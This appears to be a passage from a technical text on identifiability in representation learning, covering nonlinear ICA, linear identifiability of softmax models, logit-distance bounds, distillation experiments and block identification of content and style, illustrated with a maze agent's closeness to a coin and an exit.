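The first step removes the noise. Adding independent noise multiplies the Fourier transform of a distribution by that of the noise. Both laboratories assume the same noise, so we can divide out its transform, and their noiseless distributions must also agree.

Next, take the logarithm of the two noiseless densities at an observation x. Each contains a complicated term for how strongly the mixing function stretches space near x. That term doesn't depend on the level, and neither does Q. Subtract the equation for level u₀ from the equation for level uₗ, and both disappear, leaving

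Σ T(z) · [λ(uₗ) − λ(u₀)] = Σ T̃(z̃) · [λ̃(uₗ) − λ̃(u₀)] + constant

where z and z̃ are the two laboratories' codes for x, and the sums run over all nk statistics. This is linear in the statistics, however nonlinear the mixing is. With nk such equations and an invertible L, we can solve for T(z), which gives the matrix A. The count nk + 1 therefore consists of one reference level and one equation for each statistic.

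To show that A does not blend the variables, the proof for k ≥ 2 uses the idea we met in linear ICA. Each statistic on the left depends on one true variable, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. If v is the map from true to recovered variables, the same derivatives of the right-hand side contain the products

(∂vₐ/∂zₛ) · (∂vₐ/∂zₜ), for s ≠ t

Two or more statistics per variable give enough independent equations to force every such product to zero, so a recovered coordinate cannot depend on two true variables at the same point. It also cannot depend on different variables in different parts of the space, because v is invertible and its derivatives are continuous.

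For a single statistic, the argument is geometric. Suppose there are two latent variables and c² = ĉ² + ê², where ĉ and ê are the recovered values. The left side is zero along the whole line c = 0, but the right side is zero only at the point ĉ = ê = 0. An invertible map can't send a line to a point, so only one of the two terms on the right can be present. The argument needs a statistic with a minimum or a maximum, so it fails for Gaussians whose means alone change, because their statistic, z, has neither.

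These results apply to perfect fits. With unlimited data, an iVAE reaches the right equivalence class if its encoder can represent the exact distribution of the latent variables given an observation. Li, Hooi and Lee (2019), in *Identifying Through Flows for Recovering Latent Representations*, doubted that encoders can do this in practice and replaced the autoencoder with an invertible network, which doesn't need to approximate that distribution. In the original iVAE simulations, with five latent variables and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, the average correlation between the true variables and the recovered ones was above 0.95. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants of it failed on the same data.

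### What cubing a variable keeps and loses

Even after the variables are separated, each can still be on an unknown scale. For example, cubing turns closeness values of 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 8 and 27, which preserves their order but changes the two equal gaps to 7 and 19. Recordings 3, 8 and 17 in the table below are arbitrary maze recordings.

| Question | If c becomes c³ | If c becomes −c |
|---|---|---|
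| Are two recordings equally close to the coin? | same answer | same answer |
| Is closeness to the coin independent of the time left? | same answer | same answer |
| Does recording 8 lie between recordings 3 and 17? | same answer | same answer |
| Which of two recordings is closer to the coin? | same answer | reversed |
| Is a recording in the top 5 percent? | same answer | bottom 5 percent instead |
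| Is the gap from 3 to 8 larger than the gap from 8 to 17? | may change | same answer |
| Is the coin number above 5? | may change | may change |
| Is the coin number larger than the exit number? | may change | may change |

The first row concerns level sets, the sets of states that share one value of a variable. An invertible function of c never merges or splits values, so it has the same level sets as c. An analyst who knows which number to look at can therefore pick out recordings that are equally close to the coin, even without knowing what the number measures.

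A fixed numerical threshold means different things in different codes. An alarm that sounds when the recovered number exceeds 5 will sound at a closeness above 5 if the code is c, but above about 1.71 if the code is c³. Zero has no special meaning either, because c³ + 4 is as good a code as c³. A percentile is a much better threshold. Selecting the top 5 percent still requires knowing which end is high, but a search for unusual recordings could avoid this by selecting the most extreme 5 percent, half from each end.

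Elementwise recovery preserves order within each variable, but it provides no common scale for comparing one variable with another (last row). In our running state, the agent's closeness is 2 to the coin and 5 to the exit, so the exit is closer. Cubing only the first number gives (8, 5), which makes the coin appear closer.

If both laboratories assume Gaussian latent variables with changing means and variances, the iVAE equation also keeps equal gaps equal. For each matched pair, z and z² must both be linear combinations of ẑ and ẑ², plus constants. If z contained a term in ẑ², z² would contain ẑ⁴, which is not allowed, so z can only be a rescaled and shifted ẑ. But this spacing depends on the assumption that closeness itself is Gaussian within each level. If the cube of closeness were Gaussian instead, the same model would recover the cube and fit the recordings just as well, so relying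 on the spacing requires a reason to believe that closeness itself is Gaussian.

### Why orientation stays open

A continuous invertible function on an interval either always rises or always falls. If it changed direction, two inputs would share one output, so it could not be inverted.

The words "continuous" and "interval" are both necessary. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li and colleagues define component-wise identifiability so that each scalar function only has to be invertible. A function that swaps the range 0 to 5 with the range 5 to 10 is invertible, but it scrambles the order because it jumps. The smoothness assumptions in the iVAE proofs rule out such jumps. The order can also be lost when the data have gaps. If the agent is always either in a far room, with closeness between 0 and 3, or in a near room, with closeness between 6 and 10, a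 function can keep the order in one room and reverse it in the other while staying continuous at every value that occurs. Someone would have to determine the direction separately for each room.

Continuity does not constrain how a discrete variable can be relabelled, so every relabelling is allowed unless the model adds a restriction. A variable with the values "far", "middle" and "near" has six relabellings. One keeps the order, one reverses it, and the other four put "far" or "near" in the middle. A variable with five values has 120 relabellings, and only two keep or reverse the order. An elementwise result for such a variable establishes only which recordings share a value.

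### Is the order of the variables harmless?

Papers on ICA often treat what is left undetermined as a technicality. *ICA tutorial* shows two recovered signals with reversed signs and adds that "this has no significance". Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that people usually do not consider arbitrary scaling a problem, and the iVAE paper describes elementwise ambiguity as possibly "inconsequential in many applications". These remarks are reasonable for the intended uses. The tutorial's example comes from the cocktail-party problem of separating voices recorded together. A sound wave with its sign reversed sounds the same, and a listener can tell who is speaking whatever the order of the channels.

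Reordering the variables also doesn't affect prediction. Suppose two laboratories each train a linear predictor of whether the agent will finish the level, one with the variables in the order (c, e, t) and the other in the order (e, t, c). They learn the same weights in a different order and make identical predictions. If a variable's sign is reversed, its weight reverses too, and the predictions stay the same. If a variable is cubed, a linear predictor cannot undo the cube, but a decision tree can still make the same splits, because it divides the recordings by whether a number is above or below a learned cut-off.

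This works because each laboratory trains its predictor after it has fixed its code. If one laboratory copies the other's trained weights, it will apply the weight intended for the coin to the exit. The same thing can happen when a single laboratory retrains its model. Coordinate 3 may follow the coin before retraining and the clock afterwards, so an alarm attached to it would then monitor the wrong variable.

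The laboratories can solve this part of the problem without outside help. If they encode the same recordings, each coordinate in one model will rank them in the same order as exactly one coordinate in the other, or in reverse, though only approximately with finite data. By comparing rankings, they can find, for example, that the first laboratory's coordinate 3 is the second's coordinate 1 with its sign reversed. Alternatively, Xi and Bloem-Reddy propose fixing the priors for enough environments in advance. Under their conditions, this makes the model strongly identifiable, so even the order and sign of the coordinates agree between fits. They advise publishing the frozen priors with the results. With either method, the laboratories know they are talking about the same variable but still don't know that it is the coin.

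Some uses do settle the order by themselves. One example is the earlier question of whether speed causes collisions or the reverse, where we have recovered two disturbances but don't know their order. There are four ways to pair an observed variable with a disturbance. If speed is the cause, the only independent pair is speed and the disturbance that belongs to collisions. We can therefore test all four pairs and conclude that the observed variable in the independent pair is the cause, whatever order the disturbances are listed in. The test also identifies which disturbance belongs to which variable, because speed and collisions were named from the start and causal theory specifies how each disturbance must relate to them.

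Nothing comparable identifies the coin in our maze. Someone who picks a coordinate and a direction at random has a one in six chance of finding closeness to the coin with the correct sign. More recordings do not improve these odds, because swapping the coin and the exit throughout the model, including their distributions in every level, leaves the probability of every recording unchanged.

### Whether the name is justified

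So elementwise recovery alone does not justify calling any coordinate "the coin variable", because it separates the latent variables but does not determine which one each coordinate follows, or whether the coordinate rises or falls with it. We can say that coordinate 3 follows one latent variable and no other, and that recordings with equal values of coordinate 3 agree on that variable. Outside facts can determine the rest, as we discuss under labels and anchors. We can then use the name and order recordings from farther to closer, but we still cannot read the coordinate as a distance in metres. This limit has further consequences when the variable is a goal.

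The theorem separates the variables that satisfy its assumptions, and these may not be the ones people have words for. Suppose the levels independently change the spreads of c + e and c − e, and that within each level these combinations are independent while coin and exit are not. The theorem then separates c + e from c − e. Both laboratories would agree perfectly on these coordinates, but neither coordinate is the coin variable. A few recordings with known positions could reveal the problem, because neither coordinate would rank them consistently by closeness to the coin.

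## Variables recovered only as linear mixtures

The models in the last section reproduce the recordings themselves. Many large neural networks predict something narrower, such as the label of an image or the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Such a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called the embedding, and computes its prediction from that list. Two networks that make identical predictions can have different embeddings, but under a fairly mild condition one embedding equals the other multiplied by an invertible matrix. This is called linear recovery, and each recovered coordinate can be a mixture of all the variables.

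### Why a matrix remains

Suppose a network sees a maze recording x and predicts the agent's next move y. Its embedding f(x) has M numbers. Each possible move has a vector g(y) of the same length, its unembedding, and the inner product f(x) · g(y) is the move's logit. A softmax converts the logits to probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all moves y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, derive the matrix in a few lines. Let f̃ and g̃ belong to a second model that gives the same probabilities for every recording. Take two moves, a and b, and divide the probability of a by the probability of b. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

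[g(a) − g(b)] · f(x) = [g̃(a) − g̃(b)] · f̃(x)

Now choose M such pairs of moves. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the first model's M differences, and L̃ the matching matrix for the second model. The M equations become

Lᵀ f(x) = L̃ᵀ f̃(x)

and if both matrices are invertible,

f̃(x) = A f(x), with A = (L̃ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ

The matrix A does not depend on the recording x, so the same matrix converts every embedding. Conversely, any invertible matrix A gives an equally good model, because replacing f with Af and g with (A⁻¹)ᵀg leaves every logit unchanged.

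The proof works with differences because equal probabilities can come from different logits. As *Complete or Sparse* (2026) notes, adding the same constant to every logit leaves a softmax unchanged. Analysts usually remove this freedom by making the unembeddings average to zero. If the final layer also adds a separate constant to each logit, the embedding can shift too, which makes the equivalence class affine.

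Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that L and L̃ be invertible the diversity condition. It requires at least M + 1 possible outputs, enough to form M independent differences. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, require only one of the two models to meet the condition, as long as that model's embeddings also span all M dimensions. Lᵀf(x) then spans M dimensions, and L̃ᵀf̃(x) can match it only if L̃ is invertible.

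Next-token predictors such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 belong to this family. Here x is the text so far, f is the whole network up to its last hidden layer, and g is a table with one vector for each token. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and embeddings with roughly a thousand numbers, so it has far more differences between token vectors than dimensions. An image classifier with ten classes and a hundred-dimensional embedding would fail the condition, because most directions in its embedding would have no effect on the predictions and so could not be determined from them. The derivation covers only the last hidden layer, because only that layer's embedding enters the logits linearly.

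For the maze, suppose the agent has four moves: head for the coin, head for the exit, wait or turn back. The first laboratory's embedding is (c, e, t), which is (2, 5, 1) in our running state. Its unembeddings for the four moves are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), so the logits are 2, 5, 1 and 0, and the agent heads for the exit with 93 percent probability. The second laboratory's embedding is (c + e, c − e, c + t), or (7, −3, 3). Its unembeddings are (½, ½, 0), (½, −½, 0), (−½, −½, 1) and (0, 0, 0), which give the same logits. At least four moves are needed to determine all three numbers. If the agent could not wait, t would not affect the first laboratory's predictions, and another model could replace it with anything.

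### New weights, same output

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, with weights fitted to labelled examples. If the weights w recover a variable from the embedding f, then the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw recover it from Af, because A⁻¹ and A cancel in the inner product. We now apply this to three probes in our running state.

| Probe for | Weights, first laboratory | Weights, second laboratory | Output of both | First laboratory's weights on the second's embedding |
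|---|---|---|---|---|
| closeness to the coin (c) | (1, 0, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | 2 | 7 |
| time left (t) | (0, 0, 1) | (−½, −½, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| coin minus exit (c − e) | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | −3 | 10 |

Retrained probes agree exactly, so it is safe to ask whether a variable is linearly decodable and how accurately. Copied weights fail badly. In the bottom row, for example, the exit is closer, but the copied probe predicts the opposite by a wide margin.

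That row also shows how linear and elementwise recovery differ. Under elementwise recovery, we could not compare the coin with the exit because each had its own unknown scale. Under linear recovery, we can compare them once we have labels to train a probe on, even if no coordinate tracks the coin or the exit alone.

An invertible matrix also preserves subspaces, so embeddings that lie in a plane still lie in a plane after the mapping, and parallel changes stay parallel. But it can change angles and lengths. A step towards the coin changes the first laboratory's embedding by (1, 0, 0) and extra time changes it by (0, 0, 1), so the two changes are perpendicular. In the second laboratory, the changes are (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), which are about 55 degrees apart, and the coin step is 1.7 times as long as in the first. A finding based on the cosine similarity of two embeddings, or on which embedding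 is nearest to a given one, may therefore hold in one perfect model and fail in another.

Even the guarantee about retrained probes holds only if the fitting method does not favour one code over another. Many analysts penalize large weights, which can violate this condition. The squared weights of the coin probe add up to 1 in the first laboratory and ½ in the second, so the same method penalizes the first probe more, and the two probes' accuracies can differ.

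Predictors that use one coordinate at a time have no such guarantee, as an experiment by Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* shows. They whitened embeddings of cell images (removing all correlations and giving every coordinate the same variance), then trained decision trees to detect edits to a particular gene. As a control, they also rotated the whitened embeddings at random before training the trees. A rotation neither adds nor removes information, and a linear probe could undo it, but the trees did worse after the rotation for five of the six genes. For the gene HCK, the score fell from 0.693 to 0.668, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Trees performed well on the cubed variables in the last section because cubing keeps the variables separate, whereas rotation mixes them.

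### Predictions that are only nearly equal

All of this assumes identical predictions, which no two trained networks make. Whether nearly identical predictions imply nearly linear relations between embeddings depends on what "nearly" means.

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages the difference between two models' log-probabilities, weighting each outcome by the probability that one of the models gives it. The 2025 paper by Nielsen and colleagues proves that a small KL divergence guarantees nothing about the embeddings. Their construction is simple enough to picture in two dimensions:

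1. Place the unembeddings of all labels on a circle of radius ρ, and let the embedding of each input point most nearly towards its most likely label.
2. Build a second model by shuffling the labels around the circle, and move each input's embedding along with its label. The labels now have different neighbours, and for suitable shuffles no matrix turns one arrangement into the other.
3. Increase ρ and leave the embeddings where they are. Both models become almost certain of the same label for each input, so the KL divergence goes to zero.

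In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 lowered the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two embeddings are linear transformations of each other and 0 when they are linearly unrelated, never exceeded 0.001.

It follows that two classifiers can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and have embeddings that are not related by any linear map. Nielsen and colleagues also looked for this in practice, using image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings and ten classes. In one training run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This is good evidence that models can perform equally well without having similar embeddings. It isn't an instance of the theorem, though, because the KL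 divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is far from small.

The problem comes from unlikely outcomes, whose probabilities can change greatly with little effect on the KL divergence. In our example state, the agent turns back with a probability of 0.6 percent. Suppose another model lowers the logit for turning back from 0 to −5. The probability drops to about 0.004 percent, roughly 150 times smaller, but the KL divergence at this state is only 0.025. If such errors vary nonlinearly from state to state, no single matrix can map one embedding to the other. This problem is especially likely in language models, since usually only a few of their tens of thousands of tokens are plausible at any point.

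Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore compare the logits directly. Their distance is the root mean square, over inputs, of the length of the difference between the two models' logit vectors, after centring each vector at zero. In the example just given, the difference has a length of 4.3 despite the tiny KL divergence. With d for this distance, they prove that

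mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ)

where μ is the M-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the logits, or roughly how much the logits vary in the direction in which the embedding affects them least. A small logit distance therefore does make the embeddings nearly linear transformations of each other, unless some direction hardly affects the logits at all. A related theorem covers probes. If a linear probe reproduces the probabilities of a concept's values from one model's embedding, the error of the best linear probe on the other model is at most a constant times d².

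Can a small KL divergence guarantee a small logit distance? Only if no probability falls below some floor τ, and even then the guarantee is weak:

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor about 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.0001 would then guarantee only that the logit distance is below about 48. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ is essentially the best possible, so a better proof would not make the guarantee much tighter.

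This matters for distillation, in which a "student" network learns to copy the predictions of a "teacher". In one experiment, the teacher learned to classify synthetic bird images into 33 species and to make one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour, linearly decodable. Some students minimized the KL divergence from the teacher, and others minimized a logit distance, either the squared distance above or a variant that sums absolute differences.

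| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy, linear probe | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The KL student named species slightly better than its teacher, but its attribute accuracy was close to the chance level of 0.03. Matching a teacher's answers therefore does not guarantee that a student learns the teacher's concepts. The logit students kept most of the attribute information but still lost 17 to 20 percentage points, so even a mean canonical correlation of 0.99 does not guarantee that a concept is preserved intact.

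Nielsen and colleagues did not run experiments on language models, which they name as the next step. They also note that the logits of very unlikely labels may be mostly noise, which a student that minimizes the logit distance has to copy. Embeddings can still be similar in practice when the guarantee is weak. In the 2025 paper, wider networks trained on a simple synthetic task had more similar embeddings, and other researchers have reported strong linear similarity after ordinary training. Something besides closeness in KL must be responsible, perhaps the early phase of training.

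### How well trained models line up

In 2020, Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that their last layers were more linearly related than their earlier layers, as the theorem would suggest. Nelson and colleagues have since measured how far pairs of separately trained models are from agreement. They also call the two kinds of agreement described earlier *statistical* and *structural* identifiability. The softmax theorem establishes only statistical identifiability, which means that every training run gives the same representation up to some simple transformation. Structural identifiability also requires that representation to match the variables that generated the data.

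For each pair of models, Nelson and colleagues fed the same inputs to both and looked for the map that best turned one embedding into the other. They tried four kinds of map:

- reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs;
- a rigid map, meaning a rotation or reflection with one overall change of scale;
- any matrix;
- ICA on each model separately, followed by reordering and sign flips.

The table gives the average remaining error as a fraction of the largest distance between any two embeddings. Pythia-160M is a small language model, ResNet-18 is an image classifier, and a masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of its input.

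| Pair | Reordering | Rigid map | Any matrix | ICA, then reordering | Share of the gap that ICA closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, one pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, another pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 40% |

The gap in the last column is the difference between the error of reordering and the error of the best rigid map. Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of the language models as excellent, which seems generous. Its error of 0.131 is several times that of either autoencoder pair, although the softmax theorem applies most directly to the language models. Dividing by the *largest* distance also makes errors look small if a few embeddings lie far from the rest. The embeddings came from the models' own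 training data, and the fitted maps were not checked on a separate set. This understates the matrix's error most, because the matrix has the most free parameters. Still, in every pair a matrix brought the models much closer than reordering did, so these models clearly do not share individual coordinates.

If one embedding is exactly a matrix times the other, whitening both leaves only a rotation or reflection between them, as in linear ICA. If ICA then reaches the same clear optimum in both models, the two laboratories get the same coordinates, apart from order and sign. Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate version of this without assuming that independent variables generated the data, but their result requires a sharp optimum, which rules out Gaussian embeddings.

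ICA, which needs no labels, removed between a quarter and three fifths of the gap. For the language models it removed a quarter, so running ICA on a language model's last layer will probably leave most of the mixing between its variables.

Nelson and colleagues also extend the theory to earlier layers. If two networks compute the same outputs, and the layers between an earlier layer and the output hardly stretch or shrink distances, the networks' embeddings at that earlier layer agree approximately up to a rigid map. They concede that this condition on distances is hard to test.

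### From a matrix to a reordering

Laboratories can agree on their results without having separated the true variables. Separating them requires assuming that the embedding is a matrix times the true variables, and then finding a further constraint that determines the matrix up to the order, sign and scale of the variables.

**Independent, non-Gaussian variables.** Here linear ICA can be applied to the embedding instead of the observations. Nelson and colleagues give conditions under which an autoencoder recovers a linear mixture of the true variables and ICA then separates them. The true variables must be independent and non-Gaussian, the true mixing function and the learned decoder must roughly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reproduce its input perfectly. They tested the method on four sets of images whose true factors are known. On a scale where 1 means that each recovered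 number depends on only one factor, ICA raised the average score of an ordinary autoencoder from 0.39 to 0.65, slightly above the best of three specialized methods. On the only set of real photographs, which shows a robot arm, the score rose only from 0.42 to 0.44.

ICA assumes that the variables are independent, which is a strong assumption for concepts. If the coin is often near the exit, for example, closeness to the coin and closeness to the exit are correlated, and ICA may not return a combination that matches closeness to the coin.

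*Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2024) uses many prediction tasks that share one embedding. Each task has its own weights and predicts its own numerical target. With M tasks whose weights are linearly independent, the argument from the softmax proof shows that perfect predictions determine the embedding up to multiplication by a matrix. M tasks are enough, rather than M + 1, because without a softmax there is no unknown constant to cancel.

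To remove the matrix, Chen and colleagues assume that the roles of the variables change between tasks. In one task, closeness to the coin and to the exit might determine the target, while the time left is a consequence of it. In another, the time left might be a cause and closeness to the coin a consequence. Given the task and the target, their model assigns each cause a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one, and each consequence a Gaussian whose mean depends on the target. Variables that play different roles therefore behave differently across tasks, which makes any mixture of them detectable, much as levels with different variances did for the iVAE. The variables can then be recovered up to order and scale. But if closeness to the coin and closeness to the exit were causes in every task, both would have the same standard Gaussian distribution throughout, and no number of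 tasks would rule out a rotation of the two.

**Sparsity.** *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) first tries to justify the assumption that language models have true variables to unmix. It treats concepts such as tense or sentiment as discrete latent variables behind the text. The last-layer embedding is then approximately a matrix times the log-probabilities of the concepts' values given the text, plus a constant, under three conditions: the diversity condition holds, the text so far leaves almost no doubt about the concepts, and the likely concepts vary little from one next token to another. The embedding therefore mixes these log-probabilities rather than the concepts themselves.

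Liu and colleagues acknowledge that undoing this mixture is ill-posed, since many decompositions produce the same embedding. There may also be more concepts than dimensions, in which case the matrix has no inverse and even linear recovery fails. To address this, they assume that only a few concepts are active in any text. Under suitable conditions, this sparsity can make a decomposition unique, but with limited data several sparse decompositions may fit equally well, and some may capture only noise.

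### Presence without a coordinate

Even when none of these extra assumptions holds, we can say whether closeness to the coin is *present* in the representation, meaning that some linear probe recovers it. The answer is the same for every perfect model, though the probe itself may differ. To check, we need labels to train and test the probe, and a measure of fit such as R², which can itself be misleading.

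This kind of presence is weaker evidence about a network's hidden workings than it may seem. The derivation expresses the embedding as a matrix times M log-ratios of output probabilities, so a linear probe at the last layer can find only linear functions of those log-ratios. In our example, closeness to the coin equals the log-ratio between heading for the coin and turning back, so anyone with the full output probabilities could compute it without examining the network's internals. The information may still be easy to miss, because much of it can lie in the probabilities of outcomes that almost never happen, as with the bird attributes.

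Under linear recovery, we cannot say that coordinate 1 *is* the coin variable. Under elementwise recovery, each coordinate followed a single variable, and we lacked only the variable's name and whether the coordinate rose or fell with it. Linear recovery does not guarantee even that separation. Coordinate 1 is closeness to the coin in one laboratory and c + e in the other, although their models make identical predictions. If each laboratory named coordinate 1 after what the recordings that give it the highest values have in common, they would choose different names. A trained probe picks out a direction that we can call "coin", but the name comes from the labels, and the direction belongs to one model. The next laboratory has to find its own direction. A vector for *changing* the variable raises further uniqueness problems, which we leave to the discussion of steering.

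## Variables recovered in blocks or partly mixed with others

Many theorems separate some variables from others without separating them all. They fall between affine theorems, which allow every recovered number to mix all the variables, and elementwise theorems, which allow no mixing. The true variables that each recovered number may still contain depend on what changes in the data and what stays the same.

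### What two recordings have in common

Suppose every maze recording has a partner in which the agent, the coin and the exit are in the same places but a different amount of time is left. The partner of the state (2, 5, 1) might then be (2, 5, 4). In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) call the part that stays the same the content and the part that may change the style. Here the content is (c, e) and the style is t. Their motivation was image models that learn from two altered copies of the same picture, such as a crop and a recoloured version.

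They give the encoder g one output for each content variable, with values between 0 and 1, and train it to minimize

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x and x̃ are the two recordings in a pair and H is the entropy, which is highest when the outputs are spread evenly over all possible values. The squared difference rewards outputs that agree within each pair. The entropy term stops the encoder from achieving this by giving every recording the same output.

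Theorem 4.4 shows that such an encoder *block-identifies* the content, which means that its outputs contain all the information about the content and no other information. In the maze, the two outputs equal h(c, e) for some invertible function h. The proof has three steps:

1. The best encoder agrees perfectly within pairs, so it gives (2, 5, 1) and (2, 5, 4) the same outputs.
2. Suppose the outputs depended on the time left at some point. Because all the functions are smooth, they would also depend on it in a small region around that point. Some pairs would fall in this region and get different outputs, which contradicts step 1.
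3. The best encoder also spreads its outputs evenly. A smooth function that does this without changing the number of dimensions must be invertible, so no information about the content is lost.

The theorem requires a smooth, invertible mixing function and a positive density for almost every combination of latent values. Every style variable must have some chance of changing, but it may always change together with others. The content variables may depend on each other and may cause the style.

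This argument doesn't separate c from e. Any smooth rearrangement of the unit square that keeps the outputs evenly spread leaves the loss unchanged, including the percentile rotation that mixed coin and exit in nonlinear ICA. The encoder cannot separate correlated variables, because outputs spread evenly over a square are independent of each other. If the coin is often near the exit, c and e are dependent, and any invertible function of c alone is also dependent on any invertible function of e alone. One output therefore can't represent only the coin while the other represents only the exit. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, point out this conflict and avoid it by applying the entropy term to a further transformation of the outputs.

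In simulations with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict content from the encoder's outputs with an R² of at least 0.98. The R² for predicting style from the same outputs rose from 0.07 when all the variables were independent to 0.80 when content caused style. Content alone helps to predict anything it causes, so this rise is not evidence that style leaked into the block.

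The block consists of whatever stays the same within each pair, which may not be what the designer intended. In another experiment, each pair consisted of two small crops of the same image, which showed a rendered object from one of seven classes. A classifier trained on the encoder's outputs identified the right class 14 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The outputs predicted the background colour almost perfectly, so it would have been wrong to label this block "the object". When von Kügelgen and colleagues also distorted the colours at random, the two crops no longer shared a background colour, and the classifier's accuracy rose to 100 percent.

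### Views that show only some of the variables

In a pair of altered recordings, both recordings depend on every variable. Yao and colleagues allow any number of views, each of which depends on only some of the variables. Their example is a patient who has an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test, each of which gives only partial information about the patient's health. Comparing a group of views recovers, as a block, the variables that all of those views depend on.

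This can produce very small blocks. Suppose a camera shows the agent, the coin and the exit but not the clock, while a microphone picks up a hum from the coin and the ticking of the clock. The camera depends on c and e, and the microphone on c and t. If the two encoders always agree, then

g₁(c, e) = g₂(c, t)

If e changes while c and t stay fixed, the right-hand side stays the same. The left-hand side must too, so g₁ cannot depend on e. By the same argument, g₂ cannot depend on t. The shared block is closeness to the coin alone, as in elementwise recovery.

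The worked example of Yao and colleagues has six variables and four views, and each view depends on five of the variables. Comparing views 1 and 2 recovers a block of four variables, adding view 3 narrows it to three, and comparing all four views leaves two. These two appear in every view, so no comparison can separate them. Yao and colleagues also prove that one encoder per view is enough for all the comparisons. The analyst has to know how many variables each view depends on, but not how many any group of views shares.

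*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, by Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), generalizes this and derives 31 existing identification results as special cases. The property that several data sets share determines which block we can recover. This property may be the values of some variables, as in paired recordings, or only their distribution, as in levels of a game, or their relation to a label. It need not come from a causal intervention, but with minor exceptions the analyst has to know in advance which data sets share it.

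Blocks can also come from data without pairs. A preprint by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, considers noise that depends on the latent variables. Its example is a chest X-ray, where lung cancer may affect how deeply the patient breathes in, and both affect many parts of the image. The main theorem separates the latent variables from this noise but leaves them mixed with each other. It assumes, among other things, that three parts of the observation are close to independent once the latent variables are known. If the parts are too far from independent, a further theorem only bounds the error, and the bound grows with that distance. To separate the individual latent variables, Li and colleagues have to assume that these variables are independent and that each affects the observations in a sufficiently sparse pattern.

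### Variables that never vary separately

Now suppose the coin always lies at the exit. Then c, e, their average and 2c − e are all equal in every recording. They differ only when the coin and the exit are apart, as in our running state (2, 5, 1), where they are 2, 5, 3.5 and −1. Recordings from the original levels give us no reason to prefer one of them, however many we collect and however we pair them. The theorems above do not apply because they require a positive density, and here every state in which c and e differ has probability zero.

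The problem can also arise, less obviously, when the recordings contain every combination of c and e. Suppose the coin and the exit appear in many different positions, but whoever edits a level to make a pair moves both objects or neither. Each pair then either preserves both closeness values or can change both, so the pairs distinguish the coin and exit from the clock but not from each other.

We can separate a variable without changing it on its own. If some edits change the coin and the clock but leave closeness to the exit, e, as it was, then e is the only variable the two members of each pair share, and we recover it by itself. To separate the coin from e, we need some pairs in which one changes and the other doesn't.

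In *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025) study how the available interventions determine the level of detail we can recover. They use pairs of observations from before and after a random, unknown intervention, which cuts the targeted variables off from their usual causes. Earlier work had shown that such pairs are enough to recover every variable separately, along with the causal graph, if the number of variables is known and each variable is sometimes the only target. Li and colleagues call this setting highly restrictive and allow interventions on arbitrary groups of variables.

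The price is that we recover only an abstraction, which is a coarser causal model whose variables may stand for several of the original ones. A true model θ* is identifiable up to an abstraction θ if

p(θ′) = p(θ*) implies θ ⪯ θ′

for every admissible model θ′, where p is the distribution of the pairs and ⪯ means "is coarser than or as coarse as". In other words, the abstraction contains what all the equally good models have in common. If the only interventions on the maze reset the clock or move coin and exit together, any invertible recoding of the pair (c, e) fits just as well. What the models have in common is then the clock and one two-dimensional variable for coin and exit.

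### Mixing in one direction

Within a block, each recovered number may depend on any of the block's true variables. Other theorems allow mixing in only one direction, so the number recovered for one variable may depend on a second variable, but not the reverse. A graph can describe all these cases, with an arrow from a true variable to a recovered number whenever the theorem allows that dependence. Elementwise recovery has one arrow into each number, linear recovery has every possible arrow, and block recovery has every arrow within each block. Other patterns give partial disentanglement, in which some numbers depend on only one variable and others depend on several.

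The pattern has to be consistent. If the coin number may contain the exit and the exit number may contain the clock, translating between laboratories twice could bring the clock into the coin number, so the graph also needs an arrow between the clock and the coin.

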